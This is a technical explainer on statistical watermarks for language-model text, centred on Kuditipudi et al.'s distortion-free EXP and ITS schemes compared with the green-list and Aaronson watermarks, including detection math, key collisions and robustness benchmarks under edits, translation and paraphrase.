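# Robust distortion-free watermarks for language model text (Kuditipudi et al.)

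## How text is generated and how a green-list watermark marks it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's text that readers do not notice but anyone with the right key can test for. It lets a teacher, a website moderator or the company behind the model check whether that model produced a passage. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at the AI company OpenAI, described one such scheme in November 2022. A group at the University of Maryland published another, the green-list watermark, in January 2023. Six months later, four Stanford researchers objected in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi et al., 2023) that both schemes skew the text, and that the obvious way to hide the skew makes the watermark easy to destroy. Judging that objection requires knowing how a model picks its words and how the earlier schemes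 change those choices.

### Drawing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model takes in the text so far, including the user's prompt, and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

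$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary". It could well be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number determines which one is chosen.

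That random number can carry a watermark because the finished text doesn't show where the number came from. In a summary of the Stanford paper, Kuditipudi (2023) illustrates this with ten coin flips. A person draws ten numbers between 0 and 1 in advance, keeps them secret, and reports heads whenever the number is at most 1/2. The flips look fair to everyone else, but someone with the list can check them against it. Ten unrelated flips would all match with probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand.

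A watermark can't mark text when the model has no real choice about what to write. Aaronson gives the example, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, of a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which any competent writer, human or machine, would write the same way.

### Provider, user and detector

Kuditipudi and colleagues set up the problem with three parties. The provider runs the model and shares a secret key with the detector. The user, whom the other two do not trust, sends a prompt and receives marked text. The user may then edit that text and publish it, or publish something written without the model. The detector sees only the published text and must decide whether it depends on the key.

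Kuditipudi et al. want a watermark with three properties. It should be distortion-free, which means that, averaged over the random key, each token has exactly the probability the model gave it. The detector should need neither the model nor the prompt, since people who publish model text often leave the prompt out. The watermark should also be robust, so that it can still be detected after someone replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, or crops the passage. A determined user can always rewrite the text from scratch, so they only want evading detection to take about as much work as doing without the watermarked model.

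The detector reports a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as well as the text being tested. An unmarked text could easily get a p-value of 0.25 by chance, but is very unlikely to get one as low as 0.0001. The detector fixes a threshold and flags every text whose p-value falls below it. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags. If the p-values are sound, the threshold sets this rate. For example, flagging at p < 0.01 means a false-positive rate of 1%, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note in a blog post on the paper.

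A p-value threshold of 1% would lead to about 100 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays, which is a lot for a school. Kuditipudi suggests that a teacher might penalise a student only when the p-value is about one in a billion or lower. Even then, the p-value is not the probability that the student is innocent, which also depends on how many students cheat.

### The green list

The Maryland scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and researchers often call it KGW after the first three authors. Before each token the provider's software does the following:

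1. It feeds the preceding token, or the preceding $h$ tokens, into a hash function together with the secret key. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. (The simplest version has no secret key, so that anyone can run the detector.)
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which colours a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
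3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws the next token.

Softmax exponentiates each logit, so adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^δ$. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only candidates, equally likely, and only "overcast" is green. Their weights go from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to about 88%.

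The watermark has little effect when one token is nearly certain. If a red token has a probability of 99% and every alternative is green, the same δ still leaves it at 93%. An earlier "hard" version of the scheme banned red tokens outright, so it could forbid "Obama" after "Barack". The soft version mostly affects choices where several tokens were already plausible.

Detection needs no model and no prompt. The detector reads through the text, rebuilds each green list from the tokens just before it, and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green a fraction γ of the time. For a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones, the detector computes

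$$z = \frac{G - γT}{\sqrt{Tγ(1-γ)}}$$

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. Take γ = 0.25 and a text of 100 tokens, 45 of them green. The expected number is 25 and the standard deviation is √18.75, or about 4.33, so z is 20/4.33, about 4.6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which on the usual bell-curve approximation corresponds to a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 they caught 98.4% of roughly 500 texts of about 200 tokens, written by OPT-1.3B, a small model of 2022. The misses were mostly predictable passages, some of them near-copies of human text that the model had memorised.

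### How far to trust the z-score

The bell curve is inaccurate for very rare events in short texts. For the 45 green tokens above, it gives a p-value of about 2 in a million, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 11 in a million.

Repetition is a worse problem. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) ran the z-test on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys, a million tests for each setting, and found many more false positives than the stated rates allow. One unmarked passage about a genus of insects, full of repeated formatting, had a p-value of $10^{-21}$. On a much smaller sample, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language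 Models* (2023) reports 12 false alarms among 500 unmarked texts at a nominal rate of 1%, which predicts 5.

Fernandez and colleagues fixed this by replacing the bell-curve approximation with the exact calculation and scoring each combination of context and token only once. The Maryland group had also proposed scoring each combination once. The observed rates then matched the stated ones almost perfectly, as long as the scheme hashed at least one preceding token.

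These guarantees hold on average over all possible keys, but a provider deploys only one or a few. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, show why this matters with a deliberately bad detector. It uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a hundred classes and flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. Averaged over keys, its false-positive rate is at most 1%. But if a key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human-written text, because most of it ends with a full stop. Real schemes do far better, though some configurations in use still failed *AutoMark*'s stricter test, which limits how often a randomly drawn key may give a high false-positive rate.

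### What the green list does to the odds

In the weather example, half the keys make "overcast" more likely and half make "grey" more likely, so the odds average 50/50 over all keys. Fernandez and colleagues state this as a general property of the green list, but it fails when the odds are uneven. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, with exactly one of them green and δ = 2. The likely word's probability rises to 98.5% when it is green and drops to 55% when the other word is green. The average is 77% instead of 90%, so the model produces the less likely word more than twice as often as it would without the watermark. This is distortion by the Stanford definition, and it remains after averaging over all keys.

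Aaronson's proposal avoids this kind of distortion. He also hashes the context, but he leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness. As he explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), a keyed function assigns each candidate token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, which depends on that token and the few before it. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

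$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for that token. For two equally likely words this simply means that the larger $r$ wins. For an unlikely word the exponent is large and pulls the value down. Say the likely word (90%) has $r = 0.6$ and the unlikely one (10%) has $r = 0.9$. Then $0.6^{1.11}$ is about 0.57 and $0.9^{10}$ about 0.35, so the likely word wins in spite of its smaller number. The unlikely word would have needed an $r$ above roughly 0.945. If the $r$ values are uniformly random, each token comes out on top with probability exactly $p_i$.

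The detector recomputes $r$ for every token and adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens whose $r$ is close to 1. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson said a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

### The length of the hash window

A text can be distorted as a whole even if each token, taken alone, is drawn with exactly the right odds. A hash of the same context always gives the same output, so when a context recurs, the "random" numbers do too. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with a version of Aaronson's scheme that hashed only the preceding token. They asked Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from 2023, for lists, including twenty title ideas for a paper on watermarking. The model separated its items with the same comma or line break each time,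 so the token after each separator was chosen with the same numbers, and the lists became repetitive.

Hashing more tokens helps, since long contexts seldom recur. With four preceding tokens the lists were much better, though occasionally still noticeably repetitive. A longer window also protects the key. If the green list depends on only one token, an attacker could tabulate which words tend to follow which. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that a complete table takes on the order of $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $h$ is the number of preceding tokens hashed. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for $h = 1$ and 125 trillion for $h = 2$.

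A larger $h$ makes the watermark less robust. The detector can recompute the right number for a token only if that token and all $h$ before it are intact. If a random 20% of the tokens are replaced, about 64% of positions still carry their signal when $h = 1$, but only 33% when $h = 4$. An editor who spaces the changes evenly can do more damage. With $h = 4$, changing every fifth token spoils every position in the text, which is why Kuditipudi and colleagues say that replacing 20% is enough to evade detection. The Maryland group also saw this problem. They calculated that with $h = 5$ a single change redraws five later green lists, and advised a window of 2 or 3. Aaronson used a span of five tokens, made up of the token itself and the four before it. His rule of thumb in the AXRP interview was that if you expect someone to alter one word in every $K$, the whole span should be as long as possible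 while staying shorter than $K$.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up from the Maryland group, tests more forgiving hashes, which depend on only part of the context. With one of them, the result has a 50% chance of staying the same when two of four context tokens are missing. The Stanford authors reply that such hashes shift the balance of the trade-off but don't remove it. They seem to be right, because a hash that ignores some edits also treats more contexts as identical, and identical contexts caused the repetition. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed another method in 2023, which lengthens the window until a repeat is very unlikely. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that in Alpaca's fairly predictable answers, such a watermark would not survive if more than about 10% of the tokens were replaced.

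Hashing the context is still the usual method in 2026, and Gloaguen and colleagues describe the same tension between robustness and quality. The Stanford scheme instead reads its random numbers in order from a long secret list, so changing a word doesn't change the numbers for its neighbours. This makes detection harder, because if someone cuts a sentence, the words after the cut no longer line up with the list, and the detector has to work out which number belongs to which word.

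## Distortion-free sampling from a secret key

Kuditipudi and colleagues call their secret list the watermark key sequence and its length n. A rule called the decoder determines each new token using one element of the sequence and the model's next-token distribution. The claim that the watermark is distortion-free depends on a property of this decoder.

### The definition

Write ξ for a random element of the key sequence and μ for a next-token distribution. A decoder Γ is distortion-free with respect to ξ if, for every distribution μ and every token y,

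$$P(\Gamma(\xi, \mu) = y) = \mu(y)$$

The probability here is over ξ alone. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 60%, then 60% of all possible values of ξ must lead the decoder to write "grey". The same ξ with the same distribution always gives the same token. "Distortion-free" still usually means that the output matches the model's distribution on average over the random seed, as in *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer watermark.

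The property also holds for a whole reply of at most n tokens, because each token then uses an element of the key that no earlier token has used. That element is independent of the text so far, so the token is drawn with exactly the probabilities the model assigns after that text, and the whole reply is an ordinary sample from the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove this for one reply, but several replies from the same key are a harder case.

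### Exponential minimum sampling

The paper has two decoders. The first, exponential minimum sampling or EXP, is Aaronson's rule in another form. Each element of the key sequence holds a separate random number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder writes the token $i$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{-\ln \xi_i}{\mu(i)}$$

Taking the logarithm of Aaronson's $r_i^{1/p_i}$ and changing its sign gives the same expression, so his largest value and this smallest value belong to the same token. Suppose the model is choosing between three words for the weather:

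| Token | Probability μ | Key number ξ | −ln(ξ)/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| dull | 0.1 | 0.30 | 12.0 |

The decoder writes "overcast", although "grey" was twice as likely.

To see why the odds come out right over many keys, think of the values in the last column as times at which alarm clocks ring. If ξ is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln ξ follows the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that happens at a constant rate. Dividing by μ(i) gives clock $i$ the rate μ(i). The probability that clock $i$ rings first is

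$$\int_0^\infty \mu(i)\,e^{-\mu(i)t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\mu(j)t}\,dt = \mu(i)\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt = \mu(i)$$

The first factor is the density for clock $i$ to ring at time $t$, and the product is the probability that no other clock has rung by then. The exponents add up to $-t$ because the probabilities sum to 1.

By the same calculation, the time of the first ring has the same distribution whichever clock rings first, so the key number of the chosen token averages 1/(1+μ), where μ is the token's probability. This average is 0.77 for "overcast" and 0.625 for "grey", compared with 0.5 for a word written without the key. The watermark comes from this difference, so a token with a probability of 1, which also averages 0.5, carries no signal.

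### Inverse transform sampling

The second decoder, inverse transform sampling (ITS), needs only one random number $u$ per token, plus a random ordering of the vocabulary. It places the tokens side by side on the line from 0 to 1 in the shuffled order, gives each a stretch as wide as its probability, and writes the token whose stretch contains $u$. If the shuffled order is "dull", "grey", "overcast", then "dull" might cover 0 to 0.1, "grey" 0.1 to 0.7, and "overcast" 0.7 to 1. With $u = 0.45$, the decoder writes "grey".

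ITS is distortion-free because the decoder writes each token $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$. To see this, let $a$ be the total probability of the tokens that come before $y$ in the shuffled order. The decoder writes $y$ exactly when $u$ falls between $a$ and $a + \mu(y)$. Since $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the interval's width, $\mu(y)$.

This argument holds for any order of the tokens. The shuffle is for the detector, which can't redraw the stretches because it doesn't have the model's probabilities, but does have each token's place in the shuffled order. In marked text, a small $u$ tends to go with a token near the front and a large $u$ with one near the back. Unmarked text lacks this pattern. The theoretical analysis uses a new order for every element of the key. The paper's implementation saves work by using one order throughout, and the odds remain correct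 because the proof holds for any order.

ITS keys are much smaller than EXP keys. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and n = 256, an EXP key holds 12.8 million numbers, while an ITS key holds 256 numbers and one ordering of the vocabulary.

### One key sequence for many replies

In the simplest version, the first token of a reply uses the first element of the key sequence, the second token uses the second, and so on, returning to the start after n tokens. The same prompt would then always produce the same reply. The provider could avoid this by starting each reply where the last one stopped, but a key of 10,000 elements would then run out after 100 independent replies of 100 tokens each.

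Kuditipudi and colleagues prefer a method called shift-generate, which needs no memory. For each reply, the software picks a random starting point in the key sequence and reads on from there. The detector doesn't need the starting point, because it compares the text with every stretch of the sequence.

Two replies to the same prompt are identical if they start at the same point in the key, so a key of length n = 256 allows at most 256 different replies to a prompt. By the birthday paradox, the first repeated starting point should come after about 20 calls. Among ten replies, the chance that at least two share a starting point is 16%.

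Replies with different starting points can still overlap. If one reply begins at element 1,000 and another at element 1,030, the 31st token of the first and the first token of the second use the same random numbers. The model's distributions at those two places usually differ, so the replies become slightly correlated rather than identical. For Q replies of m tokens each, the paper bounds the total distortion by the probability that any element is used twice, which is negligible only if n is much larger than mQ².

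For ten replies of 100 tokens, mQ² is 10,000. A key of just that length is too short. The chance that ten stretches of 100 elements all miss one another on a circle of 10,000 is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{Qm}{n}\right)^{Q-1} = 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

so some of them overlap with a probability of about 0.6. Bringing this down to 1% takes a key of about 900,000 elements.

A longer key makes detection slower, since the detector has more places to search. Kuditipudi and colleagues timed their detectors on a laptop with a key of length n = 10,000. Detection time grows in proportion to n, so multiplying their times by 90 gives a rough estimate for the longer key. The suffix "-edit" marks the versions that allow for inserted and deleted tokens.

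| Detector | Measured at n = 10,000 | Scaled to n = 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ITS | 0.004 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| ITS-edit | 0.60 seconds | 54 seconds |
| EXP | 2.20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| EXP-edit | 3.21 seconds | 4.8 minutes |

These times are for a single text, and the key is still long enough for only ten replies. For a million replies of 100 tokens, mQ² is 10¹⁴ elements, far more than any detector could search. Detectors for hash-based watermarks avoid this problem because their running time depends only on the length of the text.

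Kuditipudi et al. found that a key of only 256 elements did no noticeable harm to the text, even when they generated more than 256 tokens, and they recommend a key of about this size because it makes detection faster and more robust. The finding is plausible for someone who reads one reply, since nothing in it reveals that only 255 others were possible, but it is less reassuring for someone who makes the same request fifty times. The paper's main experiments don't settle the question, because they left out the random starting point for reproducibility.

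### How the guarantee differs from its neighbours

The green list changes the odds even after averaging over all keys, but it limits how far any single key can move them. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with EXP, which constrains only the average over keys and puts all the probability on one token under a single key. The green list raised "overcast" from 50% to 88%, whereas EXP raises it to 100% or lowers it to 0, depending on the key.

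Context hashing can use the same decoder as the key sequence. In the experiment where Alpaca-7B produced repetitive lists, the researchers ran EXP twice, once with numbers computed from the preceding token and once with numbers from the key sequence. Only the hashed version degenerated, so the source of the numbers caused the repetition. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* that contexts also recur in computer code and even in good prose. Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar* repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens about Brutus, long enough that a hash of the previous four tokens would repeat too. The key sequence avoids this problem for the first n tokens of a reply because its numbers depend on position, not wording.

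*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a stronger guarantee. An opponent has the model but not the key, and can send any prompts to a second source that is either the plain model or the watermarked one, choosing each prompt in light of earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage. Unlike the exact guarantee in Kuditipudi et al., which covers one reply, undetectability covers many replies but rules out only differences that could be found with a feasible amount of computation.

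Asking 257 times for a random string of twenty letters separates the two. A model that draws the letters at random will almost never repeat a string, while the Stanford scheme with n = 256 must repeat one at least once. Christ and colleagues avoid such repeats by drawing the opening of each reply with true randomness. Once the opening is improbable enough that no other reply is likely to share it, the software uses it to seed the numbers for what follows. A reply with too little randomness stays unmarked. The drawback is the fragility to editing described earlier.

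### The key-collision objection

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, argue that the term "distortion-free" overstates what these schemes guarantee. They distinguish three levels. A step-wise distortion-free scheme preserves the model's probabilities for each single token, a weakly distortion-free scheme preserves them for one whole reply, and a strongly distortion-free scheme preserves them for any number of replies together. They classify the Stanford scheme as weakly distortion-free, along with Aaronson's scheme and that of Christ and colleagues.

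They argue that a provider can't use a new secret key for every reply, because the detector would have to try every key and false positives would accumulate. If one key gives a false-positive rate of p, then M keys give 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is 63% for p = 1% and 100 keys. The number of keys must therefore stay limited, and with enough replies some key element will be reused, which they call a key collision.

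Given the same key element and the same distribution, both EXP and ITS return the same token, so two replies that share the element always agree. With the odds from the weather example, two independent replies would agree on the word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Wu and colleagues measure the distance between the model's odds and the odds under one fixed key, and show that for both decoders it averages one minus this sum of squares, here 0.54. They then prove that a scheme can be strongly distortion-free under collisions only if this distance is zero for every distribution, in which case the key has no influence on the text and there is no watermark.

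Some of the same researchers proved a related result in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025). No detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeatedly sends the same prompt under one fixed key. If a detector can find the mark, then for some keys the marked replies follow a different distribution from the model's, and enough samples will reveal any difference. The result also applies when the starting point is random, since a fixed key sequence still allows at most n different replies to a prompt.

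The objection does not affect the definition or the proof for a single reply. It applies to the extension to many replies, for which Kuditipudi and colleagues claimed only approximate freedom from distortion, and only with a long key. Their advice to use 256 elements is the most vulnerable to it, because even the approximate claim depends on a longer key. The objection adds a proof, not in their account, that no better decoder would help. The 2024 paper leaves open a way to produce keys that never collide.

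### Measurements over many replies

The 2024 paper also reports an experiment with 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers compared the average scores of marked and unmarked replies. For translation they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Two sets of unmarked replies differed by an average of 0.77 points by chance. Marked and unmarked replies differed by an average of 5.5 points with the ITS decoder and 5.6 with EXP, more than the 3.8 with a green list at δ = 2.

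These figures probably overstate the distortion of the full Stanford scheme, because the experiment seems to have used the decoders without a random starting point. If all hundred marked replies to a prompt were identical, the comparison would be between a single reply and an average of a hundred. The typical gap would then be about seven times the chance level, which is the typical gap between two averages of a hundred. The measured gaps are almost exactly that large. With a random start and n = 256, the same calculation predicts a gap only about 1.1 times the chance level, if replies from different starting points vary as much as independent ones.

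The 2025 benchmark tested both EXP-edit and ITS-edit. With one reply to each of 1,000 prompts, EXP-edit scored 20.5 BLEU and the unmarked model 20.2, which fits the single-reply guarantee. ITS-edit scored only 18.0, about as low as the green list with δ = 2, possibly because the guarantee averages over keys. A run with a single key and a fixed starting point uses the same random numbers for every reply, so their biases don't average out. With 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts, the gap for EXP-edit was 2.4 points, twenty times the chance level of 0.12. Identical replies would produce a gap about 22 times the chance level, and random starting points with n = 256 would produce one about 1.7 times that level, so this test also seems to have omitted the random start.

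Gloaguen and colleagues measured diversity directly by drawing 100 replies to each of 100 prompts from Llama 3.1-8B and counting how many three-word sequences the replies had in common. They tuned all the watermarks to be equally easy to detect. EXP-type watermarks had among the best text quality and the least variety, while green lists kept more variety but had somewhat lower quality. Here again the authors treat EXP as fully deterministic for a given prompt, which is true of the decoder but not of shift-generate.

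Repeated replies matter because many programs now sample several answers and take a vote, or treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested the watermark that ships with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, which uses Aaronson's rule with a four-token hash. They asked Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions and sampled ten short answers to each. All ten were identical for 36% of the questions without the watermark and 99.9% with it, and the size of the majority no longer helped predict whether the answer was right. Longer replies were also affected, because a stock phrase such as "The answer is" fills the hash window with the same tokens just before the answer.

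The Stanford scheme largely avoids this failure because a stock phrase does not return two replies to the same place in the key sequence. Guo and colleagues describe the random start as an approximate remedy, which requires the detector to search every starting point. Their own remedy is exact within one request. Once one of the ten replies has used a hash context, any other reply that reaches the same context draws its next token with true randomness. This leaves fewer marked tokens, and on one set of mathematics problems, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 51.6% of replies to 37.1%.

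Recording used contexts can't work across all requests because, as Gloaguen and colleagues note in *AutoMark*, a permanent record would eventually leave nothing to mark. They therefore measure the effect on text quality even for schemes that are distortion-free in theory.

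## Robust detection, measured results and attacks

A reply from shift-generate can start anywhere in the key sequence, and edits can shift parts of it further, so the detector has to search for where the text and the key line up.

### Lining up the text with the key

The detector needs a score for one token against one key element. For EXP, Kuditipudi and colleagues use

$$\ln(1-\xi_y)$$

where $\xi_y$ is the number that the key element holds for token $y$. This is Aaronson's score with the sign changed, so a lower value means a better match. In the weather example the key number for "overcast" was 0.80, which gives ln 0.2, or about −1.6. Unmarked text averages −1 per token. Marked text averages −1.5 for tokens to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 and −2.9 for tokens with a probability of 1/10, but still −1 for tokens that were certain. The ITS score is the distance between $u$ and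 the token's place in the shuffled vocabulary, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

The search then has four steps:

1. Take a block of $k$ consecutive tokens from the text.
2. Lay it against $k$ consecutive key elements and add up the scores. Do this for all n starting points, returning to the beginning of the key at its end.
3. Repeat with every other block of $k$ tokens.
4. Keep the lowest total.

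One well-preserved block is enough to produce a low total, so a watermarked passage can remain detectable after someone crops it or pastes it into a longer text.

This simple search still works when words are replaced, but not when they are deleted. If someone deletes the 20th token of a 40-token reply, the first 19 tokens still fit the original starting point and the last 20 fit a point one place further on, but no single starting point fits both. The "-edit" detectors therefore use a form of edit distance, the standard way to compare two strings that differ by insertions and deletions. At each step they may pair the next token with the next key element, skip a key element (as if someone had deleted a token) or skip a token (as if someone had inserted one). Each skip adds a fixed penalty γ, unrelated to the γ of the green list, to the alignment's score. Dynamic programming, which builds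 the best alignment from the best alignments of shorter pieces, finds the alignment with the lowest score.

The paper sets the skip penalty at 0.4 for ITS-edit and at zero for EXP-edit. A penalty of zero still discourages skipping, because every EXP score is negative and a skip gives up a pairing that scores −1 on average. A lower penalty lets the detector tolerate more editing, but it also gives unmarked text more ways to match the key by chance, especially when the key is long.

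### A p-value from fresh keys

The best of several hundred alignments looks good even for a human text. To find out how good a match chance alone would produce, the detector draws T fresh keys at random and repeats the whole search with each of them. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of fresh keys that match at least as well}}{T+1}$$

If the text is unrelated to the real key, that key is like any other random key and is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1. The p-value is therefore valid for any scoring rule and any text, even one that repeats the same name thirty times. Detectors for watermarks that hash the context have to handle repetition separately. Cai and colleagues proved that the best rule for Aaronson's scheme discards repeated scores, and that the best rule for inverse transform sampling with hashed numbers must also account for dependence among the remaining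 scores. Like the green list's guarantee, the Stanford guarantee holds only on average over keys.

Getting a very small p-value this way also takes a lot of computation, because with T fresh keys the p-value cannot fall below 1/(T + 1). With 5,000 fresh keys the minimum is 0.0002. The one-in-a-billion threshold that Kuditipudi suggested for penalising students would require about a billion fresh keys. Scaling the paper's laptop timing for EXP-edit down to a key of 256 elements gives about 0.08 seconds per search, so testing one essay at that threshold would take more than two years.

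For most of their experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues scored 5,000 human-written news passages once, each with its own random key, and compared every text under test with that fixed set of scores. This saves a great deal of computation, but the p-value is valid only for text that resembles the reference passages.

### Watermark potential

How low the p-value of a marked text can go depends on how much choice the model had. The paper measures this by the watermark potential,

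$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i)$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of an $m$-token text. In samples of 200 prompts the average was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B (a 2023 model from Meta) and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B. Alpaca is lower because a model tuned to follow instructions is usually surer of its next word, and its prompts were of a different kind.

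No distortion-free watermark can work when the potential is close to zero, because the model then has almost no choice of text. Two independent replies to one prompt, one watermarked and the other not, will often be identical. A detector must classify identical texts the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Its false-positive rate and miss rate must therefore add up to at least the probability that the replies coincide. For a reply of 20 tokens, each a choice between a 99% option and a 1% option, that probability is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would miss at least 66% of such watermarked replies, whatever the key.

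For EXP, the paper also proves an upper bound on the probability that a fresh key matches an unedited marked text as well as the real key does:

$$2n\,e^{-m\alpha^2/8}$$

The factor n is the number of starting points the detector tries. With n = 256, the bound falls to 0.01 when $m\alpha^2/8$ reaches ln 51,200, about 10.8. This takes 250 tokens at LLaMA-7B's average potential. At Alpaca-7B's it would take about 1,100, but the proof requires a key at least as long as the text. Lengthening the key to match raises the number of tokens needed to about 1,270, or roughly two pages.

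These bounds are very loose. The ITS bound has a constant of 288 where the EXP bound has 8, so it requires 36 times as many tokens, but in the experiments ITS needed only two to three times as many as EXP. Under the EXP bound, lengthening the key from 64 to 4,096 elements requires almost 100 more tokens at LLaMA's potential, but in the experiments it increased the number needed by only 4 to 8.

The theory only partly covers edited text. For ITS, a replaced token adds almost nothing to the potential, while the other tokens contribute as before. If 40% of the tokens change at random, the potential falls to about 60% of its original value, and the bound requires 2.8 times as much text. The bound for insertions and deletions becomes useless once the share of edited tokens exceeds a constant multiple of 1/ln k. The paper proves no such results for EXP, its stronger decoder, so the case for EXP-edit's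 robustness depends on experiments.

Low-choice text is still a problem for distortion-free watermarks in 2026. In *TTMark*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) mark pairs of adjacent tokens instead of single tokens. They estimate that this strengthens the signal by a factor of up to √2 when the model has little choice. It can't help when the model has no choice. On text from Llama-3.2-3B, marking pairs raised the detection rate of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text from 50.3% to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. They did not apply the method to the Stanford scheme.

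### The experiments of 2023

Kuditipudi and colleagues had OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continue 500 news articles, using a key of 256 elements. For comparison, they ran the green list watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 1 or 2, hashing only the preceding token, which makes that watermark most robust to edits. On unedited text, EXP did slightly better than the green list at δ = 2, and ITS did slightly better than it at δ = 1.

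They then cut the texts to 35 tokens and replaced, inserted or deleted tokens at random. EXP and EXP-edit were about equally robust to replacements, but EXP-edit was far more robust to insertions and deletions. Its median p-value over the 500 texts was still 0.01 or less after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. The paper calls this reliable detection, but a median of 0.01 means only that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches at least half of the texts. These random edits also leave the text too garbled to publish.

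Translating the text into another language and back is a more realistic test. After a round trip through French, EXP did about as well as EXP-edit, probably because the translation software left long stretches almost unchanged. Going through Russian weakened detection more. Only EXP-edit reached a median p-value below 0.05, and longer texts did not help EXP or the green list. The researchers looked at a few translations but did not systematically check whether they kept the original meaning, so some texts that escaped detection may have been useless to an evader.

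Alpaca-7B was a harder case and closer to how people use chatbots. It answered 200 instructions with replies of at most 200 tokens each and a median length of about 100. EXP-edit detected around 25% of the replies at p ≤ 0.01. The green list at δ = 2 did noticeably better, both before and after translation. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to distortion, because the green list pushed Alpaca towards less likely words, which gave the text more potential than its ordinary replies. Both watermarks usually produced p-values near zero once the potential multiplied by the number of tokens exceeded about 60. At Alpaca's average potential of 0.28, that takes about 214 tokens, which is over the experiment's 200-token limit.

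### Two later benchmarks

Two groups have since tested the scheme on newer models, and their results conflict. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports its main results for Qwen2.5-14B writing the conclusions of research papers. The 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues averages detection rates for unedited text over three smaller models and several kinds of text, mostly about 500 tokens long. Both used the paraphrasing model DIPPER. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

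| Benchmark | Change to the text | Stanford scheme | Green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | none | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| | typing errors | 97.9% | 22.2% |
| | DIPPER, moderate | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| | DIPPER, strong | 73.8% | 48.5% |
| | translation to French and back | 97.8% | 22.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | none | 72.4% | 96.6% |
| | 10% of tokens replaced | 27.0% | 91.7% |
| | 30% of tokens replaced | 15.2% | 62.1% |
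| | DIPPER | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The figures from Wu and colleagues are for EXP-edit and for the green list at δ = 2. ITS-edit detected only 48.3% of their unedited texts.

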